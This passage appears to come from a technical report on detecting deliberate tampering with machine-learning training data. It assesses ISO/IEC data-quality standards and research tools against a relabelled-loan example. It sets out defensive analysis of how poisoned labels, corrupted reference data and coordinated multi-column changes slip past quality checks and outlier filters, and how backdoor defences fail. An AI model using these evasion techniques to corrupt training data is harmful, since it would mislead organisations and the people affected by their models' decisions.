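The first evaluation found weaknesses that would have helped someone tamper with the data. The company's rules required a log of users' changes to certain records, but the database wasn't keeping one. Backups were too infrequent, so a restored copy could have been badly out of date. Nobody had done penetration testing, so the product scored 0 out of 100 for non-vulnerability. The company couldn't afford to hire testers before the second evaluation, so the mark for confidentiality stayed at 2.

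The evaluation covered only one product, and the evaluators had designed the method themselves. Still, the result suggests that the standards can reveal missing protections when evaluators look for them. Verdugo and colleagues also left out accuracy and credibility, so a well-guarded database full of false records could receive the top mark if the records met the rules on values and format.

### One altered loan record

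The loan example from the previous section shows how tampering affects the characteristics and measures. Suppose an intruder uses an employee's stolen password to change one label from "unrepaid" to "repaid" in a batch of 10,000 records. The lender logs every change, encrypts the required fields and makes nightly backups. Before the change, every label was correct and every measure in the table was 1.

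| Characteristic | Does the change violate it? | What the evaluator measures | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Yes, the label is false | Labels on the list of allowed values | 1 |
| Accuracy | Yes, the label is false | Labels that match bank statements | 0.9999 |
| Consistency | Yes, if payment records still show the debt | Labels that agree with payment records | 0.9999 |
| Credibility | Yes, the label did not come from the lender | Records from an approved source | 1 |
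| Traceability | No, the log records the change | Values whose changes the lender logs | 1 |
| Confidentiality | Yes, an unauthorised person opened the record | Required fields that the lender has encrypted | 1 |
| Availability | No | Records that users can retrieve | 1 |
| Recoverability | No, while a backup holds the true label | Scheduled backups that took place | 1 |

The change violates up to four characteristics, but only two scores fall, each by one ten-thousandth. Both scores compare the label with other evidence, either bank statements or payment records. If the intruder could also change the payment records, only the bank statements would expose the false label. The outlier measure would probably not help, because four-fifths of the loans are repaid and the false label makes the record look more typical.

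Comparing every label with a bank statement would be expensive, so a lender would probably check a sample. A random sample of 100 loans has a 1% chance of including the altered one. If the intruder had relabelled all 100 unrepaid loans in a region, the same sample would have about a 64% chance of including at least one of them. Spot checks against outside evidence are much more likely to detect large-scale relabelling than a single changed label.

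The traceability score stays at 1 because it measures whether the lender keeps a log, not whether the logged changes were legitimate. The log itself is more useful because it would show the employee's name next to a change the employee never made. A security check could compare each new "repaid" label with incoming payments and alert someone when no payment matches.

The outcome is worse if the tampering happens before the data arrive. Suppose a broker who reports repayments to the lender marks the same unpaid loan as repaid. The broker has permission to submit the report, so confidentiality is intact. The log contains no suspicious change because the label was false from the start, and every backup contains the false label. Payment records from the same broker will agree with it. Only a comparison with evidence the broker doesn't control, such as the lender's bank statements, would lower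 a score.

### What a ratio hides

A ratio counts every error equally, wherever it occurs. The score for labels that match bank statements is 0.99 whether all 100 unrepaid loans in one region are relabelled or 100 loans across the whole batch are mislabelled at random. The random errors affect about five of the 500 loans in each region and would probably do far less harm to a model than the targeted changes. The lender could calculate the score separately for each region, and the affected region would score only 0.80, but checks on small groups have the same limits here as in Deequ.

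Data can also pass an evaluation despite a large attack. Verdugo and colleagues put a table in their highest compliance band if at least 95% of its records follow the rules on values and format. If a lender applied the same threshold to label accuracy, a batch with 500 false labels out of 10,000 would still be in the top band, even if the evaluator had identified all 500.

Finally, someone can raise a score by changing B, the number of items to which the requirement applies. In the earlier example, 50 of 10,000 records had an age outside the permitted range, and the score was 0.995. If someone exempts those 50 records from the rule, the score becomes 9,950/9,950, or 1, though no age has changed. The list of requirements therefore needs the same protection as a schema, and an evaluator should report A and B as well as the ratio, and compare B with the number of records in the table.

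## ISO/IEC 5259, the data-quality standard for machine learning

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that ISO and IEC designed ISO/IEC 25012 for databases in general, not for training data. ISO and IEC acknowledged this gap in ISO/IEC TR 24028, a 2020 technical report on trustworthy AI. India adopted the report unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Overview of Trustworthiness in Artificial Intelligence* (2022). According to the report, ISO/IEC 25012 does not sufficiently cover AI systems, whose behaviour depends on data, and a data-quality model for AI must also consider problems such as bias.

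ISO/IEC 5259 is a six-part series that adapts the older standard to machine learning and data analytics. ISO and IEC sell the full texts, but free previews contain the tables of contents, many definitions and some opening clauses. For most later clauses, the previews give only a title. A title such as "Change management" shows where a control against tampering would belong, but not whether the full text requires one.

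### The six parts

The series begins with an overview, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024). The other five parts share its main title.

| Part | Subject | Published |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overview, terms and examples | July 2024 |
| 2 | Data quality measures | November 2024 |
| 3 | Requirements and guidelines for managing data quality | July 2024 |
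| 4 | Process framework, including labelling | July 2024 |
| 5 | Governance framework | February 2025 |
| 6 | Visualization, such as charts | May 2026 |

Organisations can obtain a certificate for Part 3, which contains requirements. ISO standards mark a requirement with "shall" and a recommendation with "should". Part 4 describes a process for meeting Part 3's requirements, from planning and collecting data to labelling and retiring them. Part 5 is for boards of directors and other governing bodies, and for the managers who answer to them. Part 6 is a technical report, which gives information but sets no requirements.

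The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted the first four parts in 2025. They approved the European edition of Part 2 (2025) in May without changing the text. Standards bodies in 34 countries, including the United Kingdom and Türkiye, had until November to adopt it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting ones.

### Quality depends on the organisation's requirements

Part 1 defines data quality as a characteristic of data that "meet the organization's data requirements for a specified context". By this definition, whether tampering lowers data quality depends on what the organisation requires.

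In the loan example, someone relabels all 100 unrepaid loans in one region as repaid. The batch still meets a requirement that every label be on the list of allowed values, but it fails a requirement that every "repaid" label match a bank statement.

Part 3 takes the same approach. Its objective is to establish a repeatable, auditable process that reliably meets requirements the organisation sets. A lender could run such a process well and still miss the relabelled loans, because its staff wrote the requirements to catch typing errors and software bugs. To cover tampering, they would need to start from a threat model.

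### What Part 2 keeps, adds and omits

Part 2 keeps 14 of the 15 characteristics in ISO/IEC 25012, including accuracy, credibility, traceability and recoverability, and omits confidentiality. It adds nine more, most of which describe a whole dataset rather than a single value. *ISO/IEC 5259*, a short online guide, describes these nine as a new category alongside the inherent and system-dependent characteristics. Their names suggest roughly what each would mean for a set of loan records, and some kinds of tampering could affect each one.

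| Added characteristic | Likely meaning for loan records | Tampering that could affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Auditability | Whether an auditor can examine the records | Deleting supporting documents |
| Balance | Whether repaid and unrepaid loans are similar in number | Relabelling most unrepaid loans as repaid |
| Diversity | How many kinds of borrower the records cover | Deleting all the loans of a small group |
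| Effectiveness | How useful the records are for predicting repayment | Relabelling many loans at random |
| Identifiability | Whether someone could work out who the borrowers are | Adding names or addresses |
| Relevance | Whether the records suit the task | Adding records of a different kind of loan |
| Representativeness | Whether the loans resemble those the model will assess | Adding invented loans in one region |
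| Similarity | How alike the records are | Adding many near-copies of one loan |
| Timeliness | How soon a missed payment appears in the records | Delaying reports of missed payments |

Measures of whole datasets can detect some tampering that a range check would miss. If someone adds 500 invented but plausible loans to one of the 20 regions, that region's share of the batch rises from 5% to 9.5%, and a comparison with the lender's actual customers would show that the batch no longer represents them. Comparing regional shares would not detect someone relabeling existing loans in the region, because its share would stay at 5%.

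Tampering can also improve a score. The original batch has 8,000 repaid loans and 2,000 unrepaid ones. If the lender measures balance by comparing these two numbers, someone could get a perfect balance score by relabelling 3,000 repaid loans as unrepaid, which would make 30% of the labels false. Comparing the labels with bank statements would reveal the problem, so a lender should check accuracy before treating a better balance score as a sign of better data.

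The introduction to Part 2 gives no reason for omitting confidentiality. An annex comparing the characteristics of the two standards may explain the choice. The committee may have left confidentiality to the ISO/IEC 27000 family of security standards, or expected identifiability to cover the main concern about personal data.

The omission of confidentiality affects protection against tampering because confidentiality includes non-vulnerability, the measure that can use penetration testing. Organisations can still find that measure in ISO/IEC 25024, one of the documents that Part 2 lists as needed to apply it. But someone working through Part 2's 23 characteristics will see no obvious heading for a test in which people try to break into the database. The list still includes the other four characteristics that Verdugo and colleagues used in their security evaluation: compliance, traceability,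 availability and recoverability.

Organisations can adapt this list, as they can the one in ISO/IEC 25012. A lender could restore confidentiality or add integrity, but it could also leave out traceability.

### Proof that a dataset is authentic

Part 1 defines provenance as information about where and when a dataset originated, proof of its authenticity, or a record of its past and present owners. The definition joins these items with "or", so a list of owners counts as provenance even without proof that the dataset is authentic.

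The difference matters if someone alters a dataset on its way to the developer. A list of owners would not show the change, but a digital signature would. The supplier computes a hash of the dataset and signs it with a secret key, and the developer checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone has changed even one label since the supplier signed.

A definition doesn't require anyone to use signatures. A requirement could appear in Part 1's clause on provenance or Part 3's clause on acquiring data, but the previews show only the titles of those clauses. A signature also proves only who issued a dataset, so if a broker enters false repayments and then signs the file, the lender will receive false labels with a valid signature.

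### Changes, suppliers and tools

Of the requirements in the preview of Part 3, those on data-quality issues show most clearly how managing quality differs from investigating an attack. The organisation must have processes to communicate, analyse, evaluate, resolve and close issues. It must document the issues it closes and escalate or delegate those it can't close.

If an engineer noticed that the data no longer showed any unrepaid loans in a region, restored the labels from a backup, and documented and closed the issue, that would appear to satisfy the list. A security team would also ask who changed the labels, how they got access and what else they altered. "Analysing" an issue could include those questions, but they are not on the list. A note in the same clause allows an organisation to resolve an issue by limiting the scope of its machine-learning project. The lender could therefore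 leave the affected region out of the training data, which would remove the false labels but not stop the attacker from moving on to another region.

Several later clauses of Part 3 cover activities that someone could exploit to alter data or checks. The table lists each clause's title, as given in the previews, with the usual purpose of such a clause and an example of a control that would help against tampering.

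| Clause title in Part 3 | Usual purpose | Example of a control against tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration management | To know which version of the data and rules produced a model | Storing a hash of each version where the people who edit the data can't change it |
| Change management | To review changes before they take effect | Requiring a second person to approve changes to labels, rules and thresholds |
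| Risk management | To decide which possible failures need action | Writing a threat model for each source of data |
| Management of data quality in supply chains | To agree with suppliers on the quality of their data | Requiring suppliers to report break-ins and allow spot checks |
| Management of data processing tools | To make sure that software works correctly | Testing regularly whether the checks still reject known bad records |

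An organisation that manages changes and versions only to prevent accidents may already have part of each control. Many engineering teams store a hash with each version of a dataset to detect damaged copies. If the hash is in the same folder as the data, an intruder with access to the folder can alter the data and replace the hash. Storing the hash somewhere else takes little effort, but a team worried only about damaged copies has no reason to do it.

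Change management has a similar weakness. A reviewer who looks for mistakes will ask whether a new rule works and whether the engineer has tested it. Someone who wants to weaken a check can submit a rule that works as they describe, such as one that permits a new payment type. To catch this, the reviewer would have to ask for evidence that the payment type exists. The person who requested the change should not be able to choose the reviewer.

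According to ISO/IEC TR 24028, risk management is well suited to situations that involve human errors and malicious attacks. However, the likelihood of each has to be estimated differently. A lender can count past incidents to estimate how often columns get swapped by mistake, but past attacks are a poor guide to future ones, because an attacker may wait until a model controls enough money to make an attack worthwhile.

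The supply-chain clause could draw on the "development interface agreement", a term that Part 3 borrows from ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars. This agreement sets out what a customer and a supplier will each do and what evidence they will review. A lender could use one to require signed files and records of every correction. But a dishonest broker can sign it and still report false repayments, so it is useful mainly if it also gives the lender access to evidence that the broker doesn't control.

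Regular tests of the checking software would expose some edits to the rules. For example, the lender could send ten records with an age of 999 through the range check every week. If the check accepts them, either a software update has changed it or someone has widened the range. Ideally, the test records should differ each time, because someone could otherwise write an exception for them.

### Labelling

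Part 4 describes an established market for labelling services and tools. Developers who use these services depend on annotators they may never meet. According to *ISO/IEC 5259-4*, an overview by the certification company Nemko, the Chinese AI company iFLYTEK and the China Electronics Standardization Institute jointly proposed Part 4. This part has clauses on who does the labelling, which tools they use, how managers assign tasks, and how to check and correct the results.

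The general principles in the final draft of Part 4 recommend that organisations take into account their own security requirements and test for robustness with "techniques such as adversarial testing that are designed to identify errors". Adversarial testing in this sense uses deliberately difficult cases to find weaknesses, which is closer to an attacker's approach than ordinary testing is. However, the stated aim is to find errors, and the principles don't mention an annotator who enters false labels on purpose.

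The way managers assign tasks limits how much harm such an annotator can do. Suppose 20 people read loan files and label the unrepaid loans, and one of them wants to hide the bad loans in one region. This person could take all 500 files from that region if annotators choose their own, but would receive only about 25 of them if managers assign files at random. If a second person also labels each file without seeing the first label, most of the false labels would show up as disagreements. Random assignment and double labelling also reduce accidental errors, such as those caused by one annotator misunderstanding the instructions, so a company might use them for quality alone.

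Checks on finished labels are less likely to provide incidental protection against tampering. Part 4 lists an abbreviation for "acceptance quality limit", a term from factory inspection. An inspector examines a random sample from a batch and accepts the whole batch if the sample contains no more than a set number of faults. Suppose a lender compares a random 100 of its 10,000 labels with bank statements and accepts the batch if at most two are wrong. If someone has relabelled all 100 unrepaid loans in one region, the sample will contain one of them on average, and the lender will accept the batch about 92% of the time.

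This tolerance is reasonable for accidental errors scattered across the batch, but not for false labels concentrated in one region. A lender concerned about tampering could investigate every false label in the sample, even when the batch passes, and then check more loans from the same region, annotator and broker.

### Boards and charts

Part 5 has clauses on risk management and internal risk control, but its scope leaves specific management and process requirements to Parts 3 and 4. A board that wanted to cover tampering could ask managers which data an outsider could profit from altering. It could also make sure that managers whose bonuses depend on quality scores don't decide which records count towards those scores.

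Part 6 notes that charts can help people find outliers, anomalies and errors. A bar chart of unrepaid loans by region would make the relabelled region obvious, with 19 bars at about 20% and one at zero. If the attacker instead relabelled five loans in each region, every bar would fall by one percentage point. That is less than the usual chance variation between regions of this size, so nobody would notice the change.

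The report also warns about apophenia, the tendency to see patterns in random data. Even if the brokers in all 20 regions are honest, one region will still have the lowest rate of unrepaid loans, and a manager looking for fraud may suspect its broker. A chart can therefore suggest which regions' bank statements to check, but it can't replace checking them.

### The reference to data poisoning

An official statement of purpose for Part 2, on the AI Standards Hub's page for the standard (2024), mentions data poisoning once, when it cites ISO/IEC TR 24028 as a document that addresses data-quality challenges in machine learning. These challenges include bias, data poisoning and adversarial attacks, in which someone slightly alters the input to a finished model to cause a mistake.

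ISO/IEC TR 24028 lists data poisoning among the security threats specific to AI and covers it in a short paragraph. Models that keep learning from new data on the internet are especially exposed, according to the report. The only remedy in the paragraph is filtering out anomalous training data to limit the damage.

Filtering anomalous data is a data-quality check, so a reader who follows the quality standard's reference to learn about poisoning will find a kind of check that quality software already performs. Like the outlier measure in ISO/IEC 25024, this filtering would probably miss the relabelled loans.

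Outside that paragraph, the report also mentions security measures, including access control and trusted execution environments, which are isolated areas of a computer that protect data and programs even if malware has infected the rest of the system. These measures could stop an intruder from changing labels during training, but they would also protect any false labels a broker had supplied.

### Leaving attackers to security standards

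The main argument for leaving attacks out of ISO/IEC 5259 is that other standards already deal with them. Organisations can use the ISO/IEC 27000 family to protect their systems, and ISO/IEC 27090 covers security threats to AI. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Mitigation Strategy Report* (2024), from the European telecommunications standards body, has a separate clause on countering poisoning attacks. Security rules in a quality standard could conflict with these documents, and the specialists who write quality standards may not be the best people to draft security rules.

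Standards also take a long time to write. The AI Standards Hub dates the first stage of Part 2 to January 2021, almost four years before publication. ISO/IEC TR 24028 notes that new attacks often make published defences against adversarial attacks useless within weeks, so detailed countermeasures in Part 2 might have been out of date by the time it was published.

ISO says in its description of Part 3 (2024) that organisations can align the standard with other management-system standards to govern data, security and AI performance together. Part 3 requires organisations to integrate data-quality management into other processes, such as risk management, as far as appropriate.

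These are good reasons to leave technical countermeasures to security specialists. It is less clear that a quality standard can ignore attackers altogether, because some tampering, such as the dishonest broker's, gets past both access controls and quality rules. The security team may treat false labels from an approved supplier as a quality problem, while the quality team assumes that the security team handles anyone acting in bad faith. A requirement to consider deliberate changes by suppliers would close this gap and would still apply when attackers changed their methods.

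Certification could make the gap harder to notice. SGS's *ISO/IEC 5259-3 Certification* describes the Swiss testing and certification company's services, which are training and an assessment of what an organisation still lacks, followed by an audit. The certificate confirms that the organisation has effectively implemented the requirements of Part 3. SGS also describes the standard as a way to manage data quality "with sufficient controls throughout the data life cycle". A manager or customer reading this could easily conclude that the controls are sufficient against tampering too.

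In November 2025, SGS announced that AI Clearing, which analyses infrastructure projects, had become the first company certified to ISO/IEC 5259-3 (*World's First ISO/IEC 5259-3 Certification for AI Data Quality Management*, 2025). SGS said the certificate showed the company's commitment to "safe, auditable and trustworthy AI systems". AI Clearing already held certificates for managing AI, general quality and workplace safety, and apparently one from the ISO/IEC 27000 family on information security, so it seems to have combined the standards as ISO intends. A smaller company might obtain only the data-quality certificate, since the scope of Part 3 does not require a security certificate.

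Even a company with both certificates would need to decide who deals with the broker. It could record this decision in the data quality plan defined in Part 3, which specifies practices, processes and resources. For each data source, the plan could name the person responsible for detecting deliberate changes and the outside evidence they will use. A customer who wants to know what a certificate covers should ask for the organisation's list of data requirements and check whether any would fail if a supplier lied.

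## A 2026 test of the ISO quality measures on corrupted tables

Organisations hardly use the ISO measures, so there was little evidence of which errors the measures detect. In October 2026, Jung and colleagues presented dqmeasure, a free software library that computes 20 measures from ISO/IEC 25024 and ISO/IEC 5259. They tested it on tables to which they had added errors. The errors imitate accidental mistakes, but some resemble changes an attacker would choose.

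### Making the measures computable

The standards define most measures as a ratio of acceptable items to all items, but programming a measure also requires specifying whether the score describes a column or a whole table, which items to count, what condition each item must meet and what outside information the condition uses. For example, the range measure scores a column by the share of its filled-in cells whose values lie between two limits. The limits are outside information that the standards don't supply. The standards also use "data item" to mean a cell in some measures and a column in others, and they don't specify how to identify outliers. Two people could therefore compute the same measure on the same table and get different scores.

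Jung and colleagues sorted the measures into three classes by the outside information they need.

| Class | What the measure needs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Computable from the data alone | Nothing else | Share of cells that contain a value |
| Needs parameters | Limits, a list of allowed values or a method | Range, syntactic accuracy, outliers |
| Needs human judgement | An expert's or user's opinion | Ease of access for users, representativeness |

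Seven of the library's measures belong to the first class and thirteen to the second. The library leaves out the third class, which nobody can automate. It also has no measures of traceability or credibility, because it covers only characteristics that a program can assess from a single table. It therefore can't show who entered or changed a value.

An expert can set the parameters for the thirteen measures. Otherwise, the library derives most of them from clean reference data, much as Deequ generates draft rules from existing records. For example, it takes both the range and the list of allowed values from the entries in the reference data.

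### Six kinds of error in a hospital table

The first experiment used HOSP, a table of hospital data with 1,000 rows and 20 columns that researchers often use to test data-cleaning methods. Jung and colleagues dropped three uninformative columns and divided the rows into five parts. They fitted the measures' parameters on four parts, added errors to the fifth, and scored it with the measures. They repeated this until they had scored all five parts.

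The researchers added one kind of error at a time, to between 1% and 50% of the values in each affected column. They emptied single cells or whole records, misspelled words, swapped values for others from the same column, changed numbers to outliers, or divided numbers by 100 to imitate a wrong unit. The table shows how much the scores of six measures changed when half the values were wrong. A dash means the measure doesn't apply to that kind of column.

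| Measure | Outliers | Wrong unit | Typing errors | Swapped values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | −0.348 | 0.000 | – | – |
| Risk of inaccuracy (outliers) | −0.404 | −0.204 | – | – |
| Syntactic accuracy (allowed values) | −0.448 | −0.416 | −0.488 | −0.004 |
| Distribution of values | −0.283 | −0.381 | −0.373 | −0.142 |
| Semantic consistency (rules between columns) | – | – | −0.509 | −0.887 |
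| Semantic accuracy (language model) | −0.517 | −0.465 | −0.475 | −0.567 |

A measure that flagged every false value and nothing else would fall by about 0.5. Judged against that drop, the range measure caught about 70% of the outliers but none of the values in the wrong unit, because dividing them by 100 left them inside the range. Syntactic accuracy caught nearly all the typing errors, since a misspelled word is rarely on the list of allowed values. It caught less than 1% of the swaps, because each swapped value came from the same column and was almost always on the list.

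Syntactic accuracy also caught most of the numbers in the wrong unit, because those numbers didn't occur in the reference data. This works in HOSP because almost every value repeats, but in a column of incomes, many correct new values would fail the same test.

Semantic consistency was best at exposing swaps. It searches the reference data for pairs of columns in which one value always determines the other, as a postcode might determine a city, then checks whether each new row follows those rules. A row fails if either value in a pair is wrong, so when half the values in each column are false, about 75% of rows fail even if there is only one rule. The measure shows that a row contains an error but not which value is wrong, so the fall of 0.887 doesn't mean that it located 89% of the false values.

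Another of the library's measures gave a better score as the data got worse. It counts repeated values as a sign of inconsistency, which makes sense for customer numbers but not for categories such as hospital type. Typing errors created new, unique values and so raised the score by 0.376. Jung and colleagues conclude that an expert still has to decide which measures suit a dataset.

### Predicting which patients will fall

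The second experiment tested whether the scores fall when errors harm a model's predictions. Jung and colleagues used 745,380 synthetic patient records with 44 columns and trained a model to predict which patients had fallen. They then added five kinds of error to the test records. They deleted treatment details and nursing assessments, misspelled diagnosis codes, subtracted 100 years from some ages and replaced some patients' recorded level of fall risk with another valid level.

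They assessed the model by its AUC, the chance that the model ranks a patient who had a fall above one who didn't. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC dropped from 0.879 on clean records to 0.776 when half the values in the affected columns were wrong. The range score for age dropped from 1 to 0.5, since every altered age was outside the range, and the completeness scores dropped as values went missing. Syntactic accuracy dropped by only 0.025 on average, partly because the only damage in most of the 36 damaged columns was missing values, which this measure doesn't count.

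The altered risk levels are the change most like tampering. Each was still one of the three permitted levels, so checking against the list of allowed values couldn't detect them. The distribution measure did change, because random replacement altered how common each level was. It would miss changes in both directions that balanced out, as in the loan example.

Semantic consistency, the best measure for swaps in HOSP, returned no score on the patient records because it found no pair of columns in which one value always determined the other. Many loan labels would present the same problem, because age, region and occupation don't determine whether a borrower repays. The measure works best on columns that repeat information found elsewhere in the table, but false labels do the most harm when no other column contains the information they supply.

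### Asking a language model about every value

To measure semantic accuracy, the library sends records to a language model, which judges whether each value fits the rest of its record. Jung and colleagues used DeepSeek V4 Flash for this in the HOSP test. Three of the library's measures reacted to all four kinds of error in the table above, and of those three, only semantic accuracy can flag individual cells.

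These results may overstate how well the model would work on a company's own records. HOSP has been public for years, so the model may have been trained on it. The model also flagged about 1.7% of values before the researchers added any errors, though some of those may have been real mistakes. At that rate, it would flag about 170 correct labels in a batch of 10,000 loans, more than the 100 false ones in the relabelled-region example. A false "repaid" label on an ordinary loan would also be hard for the model to detect, because it looks plausible.

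Running time is another obstacle. Jung and colleagues left this measure out of the fall-risk experiment because one request per cell would have required about 33 million requests. In a separate speed test, they sent one request per record, and each added about 0.03 seconds. They estimated that scoring 41 million New York taxi trips would take 1.25 million seconds, or about two weeks. Every other measure they timed took less than two minutes. At the same speed, one request per record would cover the fall-risk table in a little over six hours, so a company could occasionally check a full table of that size or frequently check a sample.

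*TabClean* (2026) describes a cheaper approach, in which a language model writes a cleaning program once and the program runs without the model. On a table of tax records, the program made 118,150 correct repairs for about eight cents in model requests. But such a program is a fixed set of rules, so it has the same weakness as a range check.

### How far the results apply to attacks

Jung and colleagues did not simulate an attacker. In HOSP, they randomly selected most of the values they corrupted, and in both experiments they trained the measures on clean data. They also trained the fall-risk model on clean records and used records with errors only for prediction. Its lower AUC therefore shows how bad inputs affect a trained model, not how data poisoning would affect it.

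The measures' failures in this test are better evidence about tampering than their successes. If syntactic accuracy misses more than 99% of random swaps, it will also miss a valid value chosen on purpose. Semantic consistency exposed random swaps because they broke the link between columns, but an attacker could replace a postcode and its city together. Researchers have already designed attacks on finished models that keep such links intact, according to a survey of earlier work in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026).

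An attacker would also change far fewer values. Corrupting half the values in a column is a severe fault, but the 100 relabelled loans are only 1% of their batch, so even a perfect measure would fall by only 0.01. The distribution measure averaged 0.876 on HOSP before the researchers added any errors, because small groups of rows differ from one another. Nobody would notice a fall of 0.01 or less amid that variation.

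Even when a measure finds an error, it doesn't identify the cause. Abdelmaksoud, Rieck and Abedjan (2025) point out in *Towards Identifying Intent of Data Errors* that existing tools treat accidental and deliberate errors alike. Neither the size of an error nor its effect on a decision is enough to show whether it was deliberate. An applicant who overstates their income by a few hundred dollars may have mistyped it or wanted to cross a lending threshold. The repair depends on the cause, because an income inflated on purpose should be corrected downwards, not replaced with the most common value.

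The pattern of errors can offer a clue to their cause. *MechDetect* (Jung, Chandler and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to use the rest of a table to predict which cells in a column were missing. If the model does better than chance, the gaps are not random. Across 101 datasets, the method identified the type of pattern about 89% of the time when it could use the original values. When it had only the damaged table, it almost never classified random gaps as random. A similar test on labels known to be false could show that they all came from one region, but not whether a faulty import or a dishonest broker caused them.

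### Why an attacker would target the reference data

Every parameter the library learns depends on the reference data being clean. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that a learned list of allowed values can't expose a wrong value that was already in the reference data. They recommend that experts set the parameters instead if there is reason to believe the reference data are corrupted, but a careful attacker would try to avoid raising that suspicion.

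The amount of tampering needed depends on what the measure learns. For some measures, a single record is enough.

| Measure | What it learns | Effect of one altered reference record |
|---|---|---|
| Range | The interval that contains the values | An age of 999 raises the upper limit to 999 |
| Syntactic accuracy | Every value that occurs | A false region code joins the list of allowed values |
| Semantic consistency | Rules with no exceptions | One postcode with the wrong city removes the rule |
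| Risk of inaccuracy | The median and the usual distance from it | Almost none in a large table |
| Distribution of values | The share of each value | Almost none in a large table |

A reviewer can easily spot errors in the first two kinds of parameter, such as an upper age limit of 999 or an unknown region code on a short list. A missing rule is harder to spot because the reviewer has to know that it should be there. The library's users could guard against missing rules by accepting rules that hold in, say, 99.9% of reference records and examining the exceptions.

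Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, measured how this kind of contamination affects five defences against poisoning that need a set of clean examples. One defence, which detects poisoned images, caught 99.95% of them when it had 100 clean images for comparison, but 3.11% after the researchers replaced one of the 100 with a poisoned image. Another, which tries to remove a backdoor from a trained model, reduced the backdoor's success rate to about 13% with 1,000 clean examples. When eight of the 1,000 were poisoned, the rate was 82%. These defences work on images and differ from the ISO measures, so the figures don't apply to those measures, but both rely on the same assumption.

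Checking the reference data by eye doesn't solve the problem. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of clean-label poisons, about as many as if they had guessed. Some defences also need a lot of verified data, up to 10,000 images in one case. *SAGE* proposes a much smaller set of both clean and known poisoned examples. This approach found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images in each test of three attacks on a standard image collection, and discarded less than 2% of the training data. An expert still has to verify the small set correctly.

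For a table of loans, a lender can verify reference records against bank statements. A few hundred loans checked this way would be a safer reference than 10,000 unchecked loans from last month's batch, though they would give less precise estimates for small groups. The reference records need the same protection from editing as a schema does.

### Searching for the most harmful errors

The random errors in the HOSP test also differ from many accidental errors in real data. *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* reports an analysis of 398 public census tables. In 91% of the columns with gaps, a model could predict very accurately from the other columns which values were missing, because people who leave a question blank tend to have something in common.

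The paper's method, SAVAGE, searches for the most harmful patterns of this kind. The user chooses a type of error (missing values, false labels or missing records) and a limit on how many records it may affect. SAVAGE starts with patterns based on one column, such as age, and tunes the details, such as which ages are affected and how often. In each trial, it corrupts the training data, reruns the whole pipeline, including any automatic cleaning, and tests the resulting model on separate data. It keeps the most harmful patterns, adds another column to each and repeats the process until the damage stops growing or the patterns reach a set size. The method requires no information about how the pipeline works inside.

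In one test, a model predicted diabetes using 905 records from India. SAVAGE deleted values for people who had diabetes but no family history of it and had been pregnant at most twice. The model's F1 score, which combines the share of its positive predictions that are right with the share of real cases it finds, was 0.95 on clean data. With errors in 10% of records, the score fell to 0.81 for SAVAGE's pattern and 0.88 for patterns that other researchers had designed by hand. With errors in 30%, it was 0.36 for SAVAGE's pattern and 0.87 for the hand-designed ones. Unlike the hand-designed patterns, SAVAGE's depended on the label, which was whether the person had diabetes.

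The researchers also compared SAVAGE with random errors and with two published poisoning methods, BackGrad and GradCancel. After an automatic cleaning tool processed the census data, the model used it to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. The table shows the model's AUC.

| Method | 10% of records corrupted | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors (worst of 100 attempts) | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
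| BackGrad | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| GradCancel | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| SAVAGE | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.42 |

A developer who tested this pipeline only with random errors would conclude that it could tolerate losing values in half its records. The comparison with poisoning is less conclusive. The researchers explain that most poisoning methods were designed for data such as images and often pick the records to alter at random. The result suggests that someone could do more damage to a table than these methods do, not that deliberate attacks are less harmful than accidents.

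### From stress test to security test

SAVAGE's designers wanted patterns that a developer can read and recognise as plausible accidents, and they didn't try to hide them. Someone who designs a poisoning attack, by contrast, usually tries to make the changes hard to detect, often targets one particular model, and doesn't care whether the changes look like a natural fault. "Adversarial" in the paper's title refers to the search for the worst realistic case.

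Ordinary checks would therefore expose some of SAVAGE's most harmful patterns. If 10% of a column's values disappear, its completeness score falls by 0.1. False labels are harder to detect. On the census data, false labels in 15% of records reduced the AUC to below 0.6 with every cleaning method the researchers tested. Mislabeling 15% of records can shift a label's share by at most 0.15, which is half the default threshold of BigQuery's drift check.

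The researchers also picked 20 groups at random from the census data and tried to make the model less accurate for each one. An existing poisoning method added false records to the group itself. SAVAGE, which could put the same number of false labels anywhere in the data, did over twice as much damage in more than 90% of cases. A lender that wants to protect one group of borrowers therefore can't rely on checking only that group's records.

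A developer could turn SAVAGE into a security test by having it search for the most harmful pattern that passes the pipeline's own checks, since the method lets users rule out patterns that break validation rules. The test need not take long. On a dataset of 3.2 million loan applications, the researchers searched a 1% sample in under 20 minutes and found patterns that also reduced the AUC by more than 0.15 on the full data. Finding no harmful pattern would not prove that the pipeline was safe, however, because in these experiments SAVAGE corrupted one column at a time and chose records by simple conditions, such as an age range. An attacker can pick each record individually and change several columns at once.

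## Outlier filters against coordinated false records

An attacker who changes several columns at once can pass a separate check on each column. An outlier filter compares whole records and removes those least like the rest. It needs no list of allowed values or clean reference data, so a developer can apply it to almost any batch. It also relies on the plausible assumption that a false record closely resembling honest ones should have little effect on the model. An attacker who wants to do damage would then have to make the false records different, which the filter can detect.

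Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested this reasoning against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and plans around it. They added up to 3% false records to several datasets, used a filter to remove the most unusual 5% of each class, and trained a simple model on the rest. The filters largely stopped older attacks not designed to evade them, but failed against three new attacks that were.

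### Five ways to score a record

Each filter gives every record a score and removes the records with the highest scores. To calculate distances, a program turns each record into a list of numbers, x. For an email, these can be counts of how often each word occurs, and the label, y, is "spam" or "not spam".

The simplest filter measures how far a record lies from the centre of its class:

s(x, y) = ‖x − μ_y‖

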